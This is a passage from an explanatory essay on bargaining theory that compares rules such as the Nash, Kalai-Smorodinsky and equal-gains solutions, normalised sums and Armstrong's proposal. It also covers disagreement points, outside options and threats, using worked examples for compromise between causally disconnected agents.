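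If the other parties' ideals stay the same, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution guarantees that a party won't lose when the feasible set grows. If their ideals change, it can lose. In the earlier example of dividing 10 units, removing the limit on party 2 enlarges the feasible set but reduces party 1's share from 6.67 to 5. A solution that guarantees no party ever loses when the feasible set grows must give up something else.

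### Equal gains

Under the egalitarian or equal-gains solution, the parties choose the highest point at which everyone gains the same number of units over the disagreement point. It belongs to a family of solutions in which the parties' gains always stand in a fixed ratio. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai 1977) derives this family from axioms. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai 1985) extends these solutions to games in which smaller coalitions have options of their own, and shows that, given some other weak axioms, only the egalitarian solutions are monotonic.

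Equal gains also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. It gives (5, 5) with or without the limit on party 2, and moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (0.77, 0.77) in Kalai and Smorodinsky's pair of problems. However, its result depends on the units in which each party measures its utility.

Under equal gains, Alice and Bob each gain 0.89, and Bob's weight is 2.03. If Bob's utilities are multiplied by ten, each new unit is worth a tenth of an old one, so an equal number of units gives him much less. On the original scale, Alice then gains 2.15, Bob gains 0.21, and his weight falls to 1.69. Depending on the units, equal gains can produce any weight strictly between 1.58 and 2.24, which covers every compromise that benefits both. The rule therefore determines a unique compromise only if the agents already share a way of comparing their utilities.

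Oesterheld nevertheless takes equal expected gains as the most direct test of whether a compromise is neutral, because it makes the compromise equally attractive to everyone. Oesterheld accepts that this requires comparing utilities between agents, but argues that a mistake in the comparison does less harm here than when agents add up their utilities. The example of Alice and Bob supports this. After the tenfold rescaling, the equal-gains outcome moves from (10.89, 4.05) to (12.15, 3.38), and both still do better than without a compromise. The plain-sum outcome moves from (14, 2), where Bob is worse off than with no deal, to (0, 7.63), where Alice gets nothing.

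With three or more parties, both the Kalai-Smorodinsky and the equal-gains solutions need to be modified. Suppose parties 1 and 2 divide one unit between them, and party 3 can have up to one unit without reducing what the others get. All three ideals are 1, so both solutions raise the parties' gains equally until they reach (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where parties 1 and 2 have used up their shared unit. Party 3 could still gain another half-unit. A weighted sum that is highest at this point must give party 3 a weight of zero, which is odd for a party to the compromise.

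The natural repair is to let anyone who can still gain without hurting the others continue, which leads to (0.5, 0.5, 1). Imai's *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983) showed that a solution of this kind is the only one that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance, a form of monotonicity and a weakened form of independence that applies only when the ideals stay the same. The Nash solution gives (0.5, 0.5, 1) without repair.

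### Normalising first and adding afterwards

Agents could also put everyone's utilities on a common scale and add them, rather than picking an outcome and deriving the weights from it. A simple way to do this is range normalisation, which sets each party's utility to 0 at its worst feasible outcome and 1 at its best. Alice's utilities range from 0 to 15 and Bob's from 0 to 7.63, so if Alice's weight is 1, Bob's is 15/7.63, or 1.96. Both parties gain from the resulting compromise in this example, but the method does not guarantee this.

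Oesterheld gives two cases in which range normalisation goes wrong. In the first, a millionaire and a beggar compromise with equal weight on their normalised preferences, so the millionaire spends half her resources on the beggar's wishes and gets little back. In the second, two agents have equal resources, but one cares above all about a state of the world that is rarely attainable. The other divides states into good and bad ones, and most decisions affect how likely a good one is. After normalisation, ordinary decisions change the first agent's utility very little, so the compromise mostly serves the second agent.

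Oesterheld also raises an objection specific to superrational cooperation. An agent who knows that range normalisation favours it has a self-interested reason to accept the rule, so its acceptance is weak evidence that the agents who stand to lose will do the same.

Oesterheld considers variance normalisation a more promising method. It rescales the utility functions so that each has the same variance across the possible outcomes. An agent whose favourite state is rare has utilities that are nearly always close together, so this method scales them up. The main argument for it is Owen Cotton-Barratt's result that, under certain assumptions, it is the only method that gives everyone equal voting power. Treutlein explains this as each party being equally likely to change which option comes out best. Equal voting power distinguishes variance normalisation from the bargaining solutions, but it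 does not guarantee that a party benefits from taking part.

Treutlein constructs a two-player game in which it doesn't. Each player has two actions, and each action contributes separately to both players' utilities:

| Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | *a*₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *a*₁ | *b*₂ | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| *b*₁ | *a*₂ | −1 | 3 | 2 |
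| *b*₁ | *b*₂ | −4 | 2 | −2 |

Without a compromise, player 1 chooses *a*₁ and player 2 chooses *a*₂, because each does better that way whatever the other does, so both get 0. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the two players' utilities have the same variance, so normalisation leaves their relative scale unchanged. The third row has the highest total utility, but player 1 gets −1 there instead of 0, and so has no reason to take part.

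One weakness of this counterexample is that no compromise could have helped Player 1, whose best possible outcome is already 0. A defender of variance normalisation might therefore say that she was never a potential party to one. But the same problem can arise when both parties can gain, as in the case of Alice and Bob. Suppose every division of Alice's resources between the two goals is equally likely, and likewise for Bob's. The variance of Alice's utility is then 10.42 and the variance of Bob's is 1.67, so equalising them requires multiplying Bob's utilities by √(10.42/1.67), which is 2.5. With that weight the outcome is (8.75, 5), which leaves Alice 1.25 units worse off than without a compromise.

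The method also depends on which probabilities the agents use to calculate the variance. If Alice and Bob each spend everything on one goal or the other, with equal chances, Bob's weight is 2.04 instead of 2.5, and both parties gain. Each set of probabilities gives a definite answer, but agents who can't communicate would have to choose the same set.

### Agreeing before anyone knows their position

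One could reply that agents should accept a rule before they know whether it will favour them. Oesterheld supports this with an example in which two agents will each get a button-operated link to a distant cake machine. Agent 1 values strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite preference. On day one they don't know which flavour the machine makes, and on day two they find out. Each can then send itself some cake or send the other agent 20% more.

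Suppose the amount an agent can send itself is one unit, the flavours are equally likely, and the machine turns out to make vanilla:

| Compromise | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | What each expected on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Nash solution, applied on day two | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Equal-weight sum, fixed on day one | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

The day-one agreement gives all the cake to whoever likes the flavour more. Agent 1 does badly if the cake is vanilla, but correspondingly well if it is strawberry. On day one, both agents would therefore want to commit to the equal-weight sum. Oesterheld takes this as a reason for agents to be updateless, that is, to follow the policy that looked best before they learned their own situation.

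Treutlein answers that even updateless agents have some prior beliefs. A rational agent won't join a compromise that doesn't look beneficial given those beliefs. The cake agreement meets this condition, because on day one each agent expects 2.2 instead of 1.5. But this depends on the particular symmetry between the agents, which variance normalisation won't always produce.

Ignorance of one's position supports the rule only when combined with fairly specific beliefs about the positions one might occupy, as Treutlein's two-player game shows. If an agent thinks it is equally likely to be in either player's position, with the same amount at stake in both, it expects equal chances of losing 1 and gaining 3, so it should accept the rule. If it thinks four times as much would be at stake in player 1's position, it expects equal chances of losing 4 and gaining 3, so it should refuse.

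Ignorance is also no reason to prefer normalised sums to the Nash solution. The agents could apply the Nash solution to their expected utilities on day one. Their positions would then be symmetrical, so they would agree on the same plan and expect 2.2 each. The difference between 1.8 and 2.2 comes from when they settle the compromise, and they can apply either rule early.

### Armstrong's solution

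*Gains from trade* (Armstrong, 2013) relies mainly on the argument from ignorance. Armstrong was looking for a rule that reflects differences in power. He imagines a galactic republic negotiating with a slug that owns at most one leaf. Normalising their utilities without regard to power would devote a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production to the slug, which the republic would never accept.

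Armstrong proposes setting each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and to 1 at the point where it controls the other party's decisions as well as its own. The parties then maximise the sum. The republic would gain at most a leaf from controlling the slug, so one leaf is a full unit on the republic's scale. Because the slug would gain a galaxy's worth of leaves if it controlled the republic, each leaf hardly counts on the slug's scale, and the republic's preferences dominate the total.

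Armstrong uses the same scale as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with unrestricted ideals, but adds the scaled gains instead of equalising them. For Alice and Bob, the gains from full control are 5 and 4.47, so Bob's weight is 5/4.47, or 1.12. The outcome is (13.75, 2.24), which leaves Bob 0.93 units below his disagreement point.

Armstrong acknowledges that a party can lose, but expects this to be rare. He also argues that accepting the risk leaves people better off on average, if they are equally likely to be on either side. On Armstrong's scale, his rule gives Alice a gain of 0.75 and Bob a loss of 0.21, for an average gain of 0.27, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 0.19. Armstrong's rule maximizes the sum on this scale, so its average can never be lower than that of another solution.

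The comparison assumes that one unit on the scale is worth the same from both sides. For the republic and the slug, one unit is worth a leaf from one side and a galaxy's output from the other. A commenter compared this to the two-envelopes paradox, in which similar averaging seems to prove that one should always swap one's envelope of money for the other.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that if two parties value a resource linearly and one owns slightly more of it, the richer party gets everything, because it has less to gain from controlling the other and so its utilities carry a little more weight. If its rival had started with slightly more, the rival would get everything instead. Someone else added that the richer party would refuse a gift that benefits both of them if it would make the rival the richer of the two. This is a more extreme failure of monotonicity than the one Kalai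 and Smorodinsky found in the Nash solution.

Armstrong replied that any method that maximises a sum will usually pick one end of a straight frontier, and that realistic frontiers have few long straight stretches. But the frontier for Alice and Bob is curved, and Bob still loses. Armstrong also said he had assumed maximum ignorance about whom one might meet, and that an agent who knew more could prefer the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. He thereby largely conceded Treutlein's point, because agents with different beliefs about their likely partners would want different rules.

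One way to protect the parties from losses, which Armstrong considers, is to exclude all outcomes that leave someone below the disagreement point. For Alice and Bob, this gives (12.5, 3.16), so Alice gets all the gains. The other way is to change the scale, setting 1 for each party at its best outcome among those *both* would accept. Bob's weight is then 1.91, and both gain. With two parties, this scale always protects both from losses. On it, the line between the two parties' best acceptable outcomes has a slope of −1, and a frontier that bulges outwards must have the same slope somewhere between them, where the sum of the rescaled utilities is highest. This argument doesn't carry over to three parties.

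Treutlein notes that the Nash solution also leads to a weighted sum, so Armstrong's preference for a sum over the Nash product is weaker evidence against the Nash solution than it seems.

### A common scale from rankings

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, put two parties' preferences on a common scale. They give each outcome a score for each party, equal to the share of all possible outcomes that the party likes no better. An outcome that scores 0.8 for Alice is at least as good for her as 80% of the possible outcomes. The compromise is the outcome that makes the lower of the two parties' scores as high as possible. The scores don't use a disagreement point, and they depend only on how each party ranks the outcomes, not on how strongly it prefers them, so rescaling Bob's utilities doesn't change them.

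The "multimatum" is a procedure for reaching this compromise. One party proposes a set of outcomes. The other either picks one of them or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first party must choose. A small, selfish first proposal would allow an equally small and selfish reply, so the first party has a reason to be generous. Echenique and Núñez prove that, under mild conditions, the procedure leads to their compromise. Agents who can't communicate could still calculate the outcome it would reach.

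Suppose again that all divisions of Alice's and Bob's resources are equally likely. The disagreement point scores 0.75 for Alice and only 0.08 for Bob, because she starts with more resources and his goals do best when both agents contribute. To equalise the scores, the agents must shift the outcome far in Bob's favour. Both scores are then about 0.54, the outcome is (7.88, 5.34), and the implied weight on Bob is 2.67. Alice ends up more than two units worse off than with no compromise. A rule that ignores what the parties already have can't guarantee that they will keep it. Echenique and Núñez suggest that future work add an outside option.

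The method also requires a way of measuring how large a set of outcomes is. Echenique and Núñez show that for any Pareto-optimal outcome in which neither party gets its best result, some measure makes that outcome a compromise. The agents must therefore choose a measure instead of weights, and they have just as many options.

### Bob's weight under each rule

The weights below are on Bob's original scale, where both parties gain only if his weight is between 1.58 and 2.24. The variance and multimatum rows assume that all divisions of each agent's resources are equally likely.

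| Rule | Bob's weight | Outcome (Alice, Bob) | Who loses compared with no compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.00 | (14.00, 2.00) | Bob |
| Armstrong's solution | 1.12 | (13.75, 2.24) | Bob |
| Equal gains, Bob's utilities multiplied by ten | 1.69 | (12.15, 3.38) | Nobody |
| Nash | 1.92 | (11.31, 3.84) | Nobody |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, acceptable outcomes only | 1.92 | (11.30, 3.85) | Nobody |
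| Range-normalised sum | 1.96 | (11.14, 3.93) | Nobody |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, all outcomes | 2.01 | (10.96, 4.02) | Nobody |
| Equal gains, original scale | 2.03 | (10.89, 4.05) | Nobody |
| Variance-normalised sum | 2.50 | (8.75, 5.00) | Alice |
| Multimatum compromise | 2.67 | (7.88, 5.34) | Alice |

Requiring that nobody loses rules out four of the ten rows. It doesn't determine which of the other six to use, and the range-normalised sum meets the requirement only because of the numbers in this example.

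The close agreement between the Nash solution and the first version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also particular to this case. If we measure each party's gain as a fraction of the most it could gain without hurting the other, the relevant part of the frontier is almost symmetrical, and the two solutions coincide whenever it is exactly symmetrical. On the lopsided frontier from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7), they gave party 2 weights of 1.43 and 3.33 respectively.

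## How the disagreement point and outside options change the compromise

Most of the rules tried on Alice and Bob measured gains from (10, 3.16), the point where each spends everything on their own goals. But what a party gets "without a deal" could also mean what it gets while a negotiation is stuck, what it could get by walking away, or what it would get if the other side carried out a threat. These affect a bargain in different ways, and agents who confuse them will compute different compromises from the same facts.

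### Deadlock and walking away

Two parties can divide 10 units, and neither gets anything until they agree. Party 1 can also abandon the talks and collect 4 units elsewhere, which leaves party 2 with nothing. If we make (4, 0) the disagreement point, the Nash solution splits the remaining 6 units equally and gives (7, 3).

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, call this treatment naive. They compare it with a strategic model of the bargaining process, in which party 1's alternative makes no difference unless party 1 would actually take it. Economists call such an alternative an outside option. The two treatments give quite different answers:

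| Party 1 can leave for | Result if this is the disagreement point | Result if this is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| 4 | (7, 3) | (5, 5) |
| 6 | (8, 2) | (6, 4) |

The survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows where the last column comes from. The parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces the value of an agreement, say by 10%. A party that rejects an offer makes the next one, so a proposer must leave the other party 90% of what a proposer gets. If the proposer keeps *x* of the 10, then 10 − *x* = 0.9*x*, so the proposer gets 5.26 and the other party 4.74. Party 1 would get less by leaving for 4 than by accepting party 2's offer of 4.74, so party 2 can ignore a threat to leave.

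If party 1 can leave for 6, party 2 has to offer 6. When party 1 makes the first offer, it can ask for 6.4, because party 2 would get only 90% of 4, or 3.6, by refusing. As the loss from delay shrinks, the results approach (5, 5) when the option is worth 4 and (6, 4) when it is worth 6. In Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's experiment, this prediction did well compared with the conventional one.

The result depends on when a party may leave. In the game above, party 1 can leave only after refusing an offer, so party 2 always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. In a deal made quickly by telephone, party 1 might be able to leave as soon as party 2 rejects *its* offer, and could then present that offer as final. The survey reports Shaked's finding that this version has several equilibria, which differ in whether party 2 believes the offer is final. Sloof (2005) compared the two arrangements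 in the laboratory in *Opting Out*. Theory predicts that whoever makes the first offer does much better if proposers can also leave after a rejection, and the results agreed with this once Sloof allowed for subjects who dislike inequality.

The compromise also depends on whether party 1 chooses to leave or the talks collapse. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied one game in which delay is costly and another in which negotiations may break down. In both, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, but the two games call for different disagreement points. Suppose each refusal carries a 10% risk that the talks end for good, after which party 1 gets 4 and party 2 gets nothing. Party 1 then gets 7.16 if it makes the first offer and 6.84 if party 2 does. As the risk shrinks, both figures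 approach 7, which was the naive answer before. The 4 units therefore add 2 to party 1's share when it would receive them after an accidental breakdown, but add nothing when it could get them only by choosing to leave.

### Agents who never exchange offers

ECL doesn't closely resemble any of these negotiations. In the alternating-offers game, a party that discounts the future at twice the other's rate gets about a third of the total, but patience doesn't help an agent that decides once and never hears from the others. Party 1's option to leave for 4 didn't matter because party 1 could do better by continuing to negotiate, which agents in causally disconnected places can't do.

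If there is no deadlock, an agent's only alternative to joining the compromise is to act on its own values. This seems the obvious point from which to measure gains, and Treutlein's basic model uses it that way. But one can also argue that the agent would be *choosing* to act on its own values, much as party 1 chooses to leave, so this alternative should only set a minimum that the compromise has to meet. The agents then need something else to stand in for deadlock.

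The compromise between Alice and Bob changes a lot if (10, 3.16) is treated as their outside options instead of the disagreement point. Suppose the disagreement point is a deadlock in which neither spends anything and both get 0. With a shared weight of *t* on Bob, the product of their utilities is (15 − *t*²) × 2*t*, which is largest when *t* is √5, or about 2.24. The outcome is (10, 4.47). Bob gets all the gains from cooperation, because Alice gets only the 10 she would have had alone. With (10, 3.16) as the disagreement point, Bob's weight was 1.92 and both gained.

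Using the self-interested outcome as the disagreement point seems more reasonable for ECL, because the agents would never be in the imagined deadlock. But this isn't decisive. The Nash solution was used partly because it might serve as a focal point, and its formula doesn't specify the disagreement point *d*. Agents could all find the formula and still disagree about what *d* should be.

### Everyone pursues their own values

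The self-interested outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no agent could do better by changing only its own action. (This is a separate idea from the Nash bargaining solution.) If the agents' actions contribute additively to each utility function, the action that best serves an agent's own values doesn't depend on what the others do, so there is only one such equilibrium, apart from ties.

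A party's fallback is what it produces for itself plus whatever it gains from the others' self-interested actions. Calculating it requires estimates of the parties' values and resources, but not of how they would behave in a conflict. This choice of disagreement point benefits parties that can achieve much on their own or whose goals others advance by accident. Bob needs help with his goals more than Alice does, so his fallback is low compared with what he could get if both worked for him.

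Treutlein considers this a plausible default for ECL because it is what the agents would do if their choices gave no evidence about one another. The main doubt is that subgroups may then prefer to compromise among themselves, which motivates a different fallback designed to keep coalitions together.

Outside the additively separable case, there may be several equilibria, and the agents would have to choose one before they could even start bargaining.

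### Nash's threat game

In 1953, Nash proposed that, before bargaining, each party strategically name the action it will take if there is no agreement. These actions determine the disagreement point, and the Nash solution then determines what each party gets. The threat point is the disagreement point at which no party could get more by naming a different action. Nash proved that this point exists and is unique for two parties. Treutlein expects that it also exists in the ECL model, but notes that it might not be unique with more than two parties.

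Treutlein gives an example in which threats matter. Player 1 can help player 2 or not. Player 2 can help, not help, or attack:

| | Player 2 helps | Player 2 doesn't help | Player 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 helps | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 2) |
| Player 1 doesn't help | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

Without the last column, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With or without that column, the equilibrium is (3, 3), where neither player helps. Attacking never benefits player 2 directly. If player 1 isn't helping, attacking lowers player 2's utility from 3 to 2, but it lowers player 1's from 3 to −3.

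The players can randomise together, so the Pareto frontier consists of the line segments from (2, 5) to (4, 4) and from (4, 4) to (5, 2). With the equilibrium as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is (4, 4). Each player gains 1, so the inverse-gain formula gives them equal weights. Because (4, 4) is a corner of the frontier, it also maximises the weighted sum of utilities for any weight on player 2 between half and twice player 1's.

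Now suppose the fallback is (−3, 2), where player 2 attacks. On the line from (2, 5) to (4, 4), player 2's utility is 6 − *x*/2 when player 1's is *x*, so the product of gains is

(*x* + 3) × (4 − *x*/2).

This is largest when *x* is 2.5, which gives (2.5, 4.75). Player 1 always helps, and player 2 helps only a quarter of the time. The gains over the threat point are 5.5 and 2.75, so player 2's weight is twice player 1's. (Treutlein's paper prints the outcome as (5.5, 2.75), but those are the gains, not the final utilities.)

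The threat point is (−3, 2) because neither player gains by naming a different fallback. If player 2 names "don't help" instead of "attack", its share falls from 4.75 to 4. If player 1 names "help", the disagreement point moves to (−4, 2) and player 1's share falls from 2.5 to 2. Player 2's threat is therefore profitable even though player 2 would lose 1 unit by carrying it out, and player 1 ends up half a unit below the equilibrium.

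That last result is awkward for a theory of voluntary compromise. The compromise is individually rational for player 1 relative to the threat point, but player 1 would have been better off if no one had thought of compromising. Treutlein shows that both disagreement points are nevertheless compatible with consistent beliefs about what the other party will do.

The threat game makes no difference for Alice and Bob. Alice can't give Bob less than nothing from her resources, and she already gives him nothing when she spends everything on herself. The same is true of Bob, so their threat point is again (10, 3.16). Threats matter when one party can do something worse to another than ignore it. For example, anyone able to create suffering can threaten an agent that wants to minimise it.

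The threat game also requires an agent to know far more than the equilibrium does. To calculate the threat point, the agent needs to know which harmful actions are open to each party, including actions nobody would ever take, and how much utility each party would lose from them. The threat game benefits whoever can harm the others most while losing the least.

### The odds of winning a contest

If parties would fight without a compromise, each side's disagreement utility is the utility it expects from the fight. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce suffering in the wild even if most habitats are lost. They are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will control the future. Tomasik sets each side's utility to 100 if it wins and 0 if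 it loses, so a side with a 50% chance of winning has a disagreement utility of 50.

Both can do better than this. The welfarists could, for example, leave the large and majestic animals that the ecologists value most and eliminate many of the insects. Tomasik describes the frontier by a curve on which, if the welfarists get *w*, the ecologists get 100 − *w*²/100. Changing the odds changes the Nash solution:

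| Ecologists' chance of winning | Disagreement point (ecologists, welfarists) | Nash solution | Ecologists' relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (50, 50) | (63.1, 60.8) | 0.82 |
| 80% | (80, 20) | (88.9, 33.3) | 1.50 |

(Tomasik tabulates the products in steps of two units and puts the second solution near (88, 34).)

Tomasik accepts that this makes compromise a matter of power. Individuals can weight every organism equally in their own utility functions, but an agreement between factions will give more to whoever is more likely to win. The compromise also depends on what each faction can offer the other. In another of his examples, a faction that wants paperclips has twice the power of one that wants staples. If resources spent on one produce none of the other, a split in proportion to power gives the staple faction a third. Suppose the staple faction then learns to make staples with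 paperclips inside them, so each unit spent on staples can also yield half a unit of paperclips. It has no reason to do this without a deal, so the disagreement point remains two-thirds for paperclips and one-third for staples. The Nash solution now devotes half the resources to staples and yields three-quarters of a unit of paperclips. Both factions gain, and the staple faction gains more because it can offer the other faction extra paperclips.

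A contest-based default requires the parties to agree about the odds. If the ecologists think they have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists think the chance is 50%, the ecologists will insist on 80 and the welfarists on 50. But if the welfarists get 50, the ecologists can get at most 75, so no compromise satisfies both. Tomasik mentions such differences of opinion as a possible reason why animals and people fight when they could split the prize. A party that expects to grow also has reason to hold out. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but may grow significantly, so he would not settle early for too little.

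A related model, to which the economist József Sákovics contributed, makes the whole procedure depend on how open conflict would end. Its "disagreement function" assigns a conflict outcome to every feasible set. The parties reach a series of partial agreements, each reflecting their relative power, and the final compromise is the limit of that series. They need to know how a fight would end over every remaining portion of the gains, as well as over the whole.

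A contest is a natural disagreement point for factions in one civilisation but a poor one for ECL between distant civilisations, because agents that can't affect each other have nothing to fight over. Without a compromise, each would control its own region with certainty.

### Defaults for bargaining between moral theories

The disagreement point is hardest to identify where there is no conflict. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and treats the theories as parties to a bargain. They use a version of the Nash solution that raises each theory's gain to the power of her credence in it and then multiplies the results, so theories she finds more probable count for more.

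Nothing would literally happen if two moral theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several defaults and find none uniquely compelling:

- At the anti-utopia point, each theory gets its lowest utility among the available options. One can calculate this from all the options or only from the Pareto-optimal ones.
- At the random dictator point, the person picks a theory at random, with probabilities equal to her credences, and does what that theory ranks highest.
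- An exogenous default comes from outside the set of utilities, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

Their example of a grant-maker, Abdullah, shows how much this can matter. He divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He can fund cash transfers, worth (10, 10) on the two theories, leaflets promoting veganism, worth (20, 0), or an attempt to eradicate a disease that affects humans and some animals, worth (15, 9). The last application proposes to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals in search of a migraine treatment, and is worth (−50, 0). If Abdullah gives each theory a credence of 50%, the Nash solution leads to these choices:

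| Disagreement point | Utilities there | What Abdullah funds |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia, all options | (−50, 0) | Cash transfers |
| Anti-utopia, Pareto-optimal options only | (10, 0) | Disease eradication |
| Random dictator | (15, 5) | Disease eradication with a 78% chance, leaflets with a 22% chance |
| Funding nothing, if worth 0 on both theories | (0, 0) | Disease eradication |

The rat experiment is not a serious contender on either theory, yet including it can move the grant from disease eradication to cash transfers. With a fallback of −50, all the real options are enormous gains on the all-species theory, so giving up 5 units is a small proportional loss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take the possibility of such shifts as a reason to base the anti-utopia point only on Pareto-optimal options. Both versions of the point are easy to compute because they require only the list of options,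 not predictions about anyone's behaviour.

The choice of disagreement point can also let a theory that the person hardly believes determine the decision. Suppose she has 99% credence in a theory on which option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0, and 1% credence in a theory with the opposite values. If the disagreement point is (0, 0), the Nash solution is to choose A with 99% probability. If it is (−100, 0), the solution is to choose B with certainty. This is because moving from A to B reduces the first theory's gain over the disagreement point only from 101 to 100, while it raises the second theory's gain from 0 to 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for this result and consider it a form of "fanaticism", though they are unsure whether fanaticism is a mistake.

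Unlike moral theories, distant agents will still act if they don't compromise, so there is a fact about what happens in that case. The dispute over threats is about whether that fact should determine the disagreement point.

### Whether threats should count

Nash supported the threat point with axioms as well as with a game. According to Treutlein, the two that concern threats are:

- Removing some of a player's possible actions can't increase what that player gets.
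- For each player, there is some way of limiting both players to a single action each without increasing what that player gets.

Together with versions of the usual axioms for the Nash solution, these two axioms imply that the parties bargain from the threat point. The first seems harmless, since a player could always leave extra options unused. The second connects the general problem to the simple case where each party has a fixed fallback and the ordinary Nash solution applies. Treutlein notes that the axioms apply to a set of fallback actions separate from the feasible set, so Nash's proof doesn't transfer directly to the ECL model, though an extension seems plausible.

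One objection to the threat game is that it assumes players can commit to carrying out their threats. In Treutlein's example, player 2 would prefer not to attack once talks had failed. In their survey of strategic bargaining, Binmore and colleagues follow the economist Thomas Schelling in doubting that bargainers can often make such commitments. Without commitment, an opponent can dismiss a threat unless carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest at the time.

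Treutlein also objects that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. If an opponent threatens damage to get a better deal, an agent shouldn't use that damage as the baseline for calculating its own gains. Treutlein is unsure how this applies to ECL, but thinks threats are probably even less relevant there than in ordinary bargaining, since nobody makes explicit threats.

Coercion is hard to define. Treutlein cites Armstrong's point that extortion differs from fair trade only relative to some assumed default. Starting from (3, 3), player 2's demand for 4.75 is extortion, because it rests on a threat to make player 1 worse off than before. Starting from (−3, 2), player 2 is offering to refrain from an attack that would otherwise happen, and player 1 gains 5.5 units by accepting. The demand and the final utilities are the same in both cases. The agents therefore can't use a rule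 against rewarding extortion to choose a disagreement point, since they need a disagreement point to apply the rule.

For additively separable utilities, Treutlein regards the self-interested outcome as a plausible default without threats. In that outcome, no agent causes harm that it doesn't want for its own sake.

### The CoCo value and kinder fallbacks

The pseudonymous writer Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, tries to locate the error in the argument for threats. The post concentrates on the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, which applies when parties can pay each other in something like money that both value at a constant rate. For two players, one can calculate it as follows:

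1. Find the largest total the players could produce together.
2. Let them play an imaginary game in which each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's.
3. Divide the total so that the difference between their shares equals the difference in that game.

If we treat the payoffs in Treutlein's example as money, the largest total is 8. In the imaginary game, player 2 attacks, player 1 doesn't help, and player 1 finishes 5 behind. Dividing the 8 so that this gap remains gives player 1 1.5 and player 2 6.5. The players can achieve this by helping each other, which earns them 4 each, and then having player 1 pay 2.5 to player 2. Without the option to attack, both would get 4 and neither would pay the other.

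Under the CoCo value, parties gain by inventing new ways to hurt each other, even if they never use them. In Diffractor's example, one player gains an action that costs them nothing and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. The first player can then demand $500.

Diffractor blames the axiom that extra actions can't hurt a player, which is essentially Nash's first axiom about threats. The game of chicken is a counterexample. Two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. If my car has no steering wheel, through no fault of mine, any sensible opponent will swerve. If someone then fits a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that I swerve some of the time, and I do worse.

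The argument for the CoCo value depends on this axiom. If my most damaging action were my only one, a sensible opponent would rather accept the CoCo value than face it. By the axiom, restoring my other actions can't make me worse off, so I must still get at least the CoCo value. My opponent can argue the same way, so each of us gets exactly the CoCo value. Diffractor replies that I might pay a lot to someone who had no choice but to harm me, but this doesn't mean I should pay someone who could do something else.

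The "kinder" proposal requires a fallback that each party would still want to carry out if the talks failed. Diffractor suggests using a correlated equilibrium, a generalisation of the Nash equilibrium in which the parties follow a shared random signal, as drivers follow a traffic light, and none of them wants to disobey it. The parties then divide any surplus over this fallback equally. In Treutlein's example, the fallback is (3, 3) and the surplus is 2, so each party gets 4 and gains nothing from having the option to attack.

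Diffractor admits that the main problem is that there are usually many correlated equilibria. In Chicken, using different equilibria as the fallback leads to different compromises. Suppose each driver gets 6 if both swerve, both get 0 if they crash, and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 7 to the other's 2. The largest total is 12. If the fallback is that driver 1 always goes straight, it is worth (7, 2), and splitting the surplus of 3 equally gives (8.5, 3.5). The opposite fallback gives (3.5, 8.5), and a fair coin flip between the two fallbacks gives (6, 6). All three divisions satisfy the proposal, as does every division in between.

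With more than two parties, it is also unclear how to calculate what a coalition could achieve on its own. The answer depends on whether the parties outside it act as a single team or separately, and on which equilibrium they reach. Diffractor calls the result dissatisfying, with far too many degrees of freedom, but is still confident that it addresses the right issue.

Some of this uncertainty disappears in the additively separable case. An agent's best action by its own values is then the same whatever signal it receives, so apart from ties, the only correlated equilibrium is the self-interested outcome. Diffractor's requirement therefore supports the fallback that Treutlein started with. This is convenient for ECL, since distant agents can't observe a shared signal.

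### Threats as policies

A commenter on Diffractor's post was uncomfortable with dismissing threats on the grounds that nobody would want to carry them out. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance may decide to attack if bargaining fails, and will then attack even though it would rather not by that point. Such a policy can benefit the agent if it changes what the other party agrees to. This problem is more serious for superrational agents than for ordinary negotiators, since the agents in Treutlein's model commit to a policy once and don't revise it.

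However, the potential victim is equally free to commit to ignoring threats, and then the threatener gains nothing by its policy. The commenter's argument makes it harder to dismiss threats as irrational, but it doesn't explain why a policy of making threats should prevail over a policy of ignoring them.

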